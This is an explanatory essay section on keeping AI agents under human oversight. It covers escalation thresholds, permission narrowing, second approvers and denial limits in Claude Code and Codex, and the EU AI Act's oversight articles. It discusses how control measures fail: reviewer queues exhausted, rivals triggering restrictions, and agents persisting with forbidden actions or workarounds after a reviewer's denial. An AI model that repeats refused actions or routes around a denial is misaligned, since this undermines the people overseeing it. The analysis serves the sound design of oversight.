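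One compromise is to let the threshold rise only for actions that do small, reversible harm. Jarmak proposes widening an agent's authority gradually within each class of action while keeping a permanent minimum of required approvals. For example, the platform could always escalate the deletion of an operator's records and reserve 90 minutes of reviewers' time each day for such cases, enough for nine ten-minute reviews. But if agents proposed 500 deletions in a day, the platform would face the same dilemma with deletions.

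### Narrowing permissions instead

*Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes limiting what the agent may do. An agent's operating instructions set an acceptable rate of escalation. If the agent exceeds that rate, it loses some of its permissions, or its actions need a second person's approval.

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to €1,000 per order and escalate ten unusual orders a day. After the tenth escalation, its limit falls to €100 until the next morning, and the software automatically refuses larger orders. Excess escalations then lose the operator business, but they don't use up reviewers' time or let risky orders through. The drawback is that an honest agent may lose its permissions when it needs them most, for example when a supplier fails and all the replacement orders look unusual.

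Requiring a second approver preserves the agent's permissions but needs more human attention. If the platform's reviewers supplied both approvals, they could decide 72 cases a day instead of 144. If their mistakes were independent, two people who each catch 17 per cent of dangerous commands would together catch 31 per cent, while two tired people who each catch 5 per cent would catch less than 10 per cent. Naito warns that a separate route for excess filings needs enough capacity of its own, or a second queue will form, and the same applies to second approvals. It would be better for the operator to supply the second approver, which would also give the operator a reason to reduce its agent's escalations.

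The scheme also tries to reduce escalations over time. If the responsible person has consistently approved some kind of action, a machine-learning component can propose a rule that allows it without escalation, which the person must approve. This would work well if the past approvals were careful, but if the person had been approving requests by reflex, the component would learn to allow dangerous actions, and the person might approve the new rule just as quickly. The platform should therefore base such rules on cases that a rested reviewer has rechecked.

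A rival might also trigger the narrowing on purpose by sending the purchasing agent a series of unusual but plausible offers that each need human judgement. Under the proposal, an agent cannot create or suppress its own escalations, but outsiders can influence what it has to deal with. If each offer costs one cent to write, a rival could spend ten cents on ten offers and stop the agent's larger purchases for a day.

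Wrongly narrowing an agent's permissions could put an operator in breach of contract, so under the proposal the agent's instructions limit how far the machine-learning component may narrow them. Where two parties have a contract, both set the limits. The limits cap the damage from wrongful narrowing but do not stop a stranger from causing it.

Counting escalations separately for each party that causes them would help more. If offers from one supplier could use up only two of the agent's ten daily escalations, a rival would need five identities to exhaust them. The platform could also start by restricting only the agent's dealings with that supplier. Because the scheme registers agents to legal persons, extra identities would be more expensive, though a rival could still rent them. Operators would still need a quick way to contest wrongful restrictions, with reviewer hours reserved for these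 challenges so that a flood cannot use them up. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists a formal threat model and empirical validation among its open questions, so it is uncertain how well any of this would work against a determined rival.

### Limits on repeated denials

An agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions can also use up reviewers' time. Two developers of coding agents limit how often an automated reviewer can refuse an agent before the system takes a different step. The rules below come from Anthropic's *permission modes*, as of November 2026, and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026. A turn is the agent's work in response to one user request.

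| Agent | Denials that trigger the limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a user present | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | The user gets permission prompts again, and automated review resumes after an approval |
| Claude Code running unattended, with no way to ask for permission | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | The action does not run, but the agent keeps working |
| Codex | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn | The turn ends |

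A limit on consecutive denials alone would be easy to avoid, because one approved request resets the count. A limit on total denials in a session also catches agents that persist more slowly, but an agent that does nothing wrong will reach it too if it works long enough. At the denial rate of 0.9 per cent that Trębacz and colleagues report, 20 denials would take about 2,200 reviews. Codex's rule instead triggers when 20 per cent of the last 50 reviews were denials, however long the turn lasts.

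One reason not to stop an agent after its first denial is that it may find an acceptable alternative. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex did so in more than half of the cases where the reviewer refused an action. OpenAI tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result, and to stop and ask the user if it has no safer option.

What an agent does after reaching its limit on refused actions matters as much as the limit itself. Suppose a faulty update makes the automated reviewer refuse every action, and 2,000 agents reach the limit within minutes. If each agent then asks a person, a rule meant to contain malfunctions sends reviewers 2,000 requests. If each agent stops, reviewers get no extra work, but the agents' work halts until somebody restarts it. If each agent keeps working, the refused actions remain blocked, but the agents may go on proposing them indefinitely. A better response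 would be to pause the affected agents and send reviewers a single escalation about the whole group.

The platform could not apply the same numbers to appeals, because losing an appeal is normal. Its reviewers usually reverse 18 of every 100 decisions appealed. If the results were independent, an ordinary appellant would lose three appeals in a row about 55 per cent of the time (0.82³). The limit would have to be 24 consecutive losses for an ordinary appellant to have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching it.

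### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The article does not specify how many cases one person may oversee, how long a review should take or what should happen when reviewers fall behind. The "capacities" it mentions are those of the AI system, not the reviewers. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a workload limit either.

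A regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective if reviewers have 43 seconds per case, or that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the work. These readings are reasonable, but they don't give an organisation a number to plan for. A provider would also find it hard to guarantee enough review time when designing the system, because the organisation using it decides how many cases it handles and how many reviewers to employ. The rules cover only high-risk uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, so they probably wouldn't apply to most coding agents or the invented platform.

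Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This guards against one person's mistake but doubles the number of checks, and the article does not limit how many matches the same two people may have to confirm in a day.
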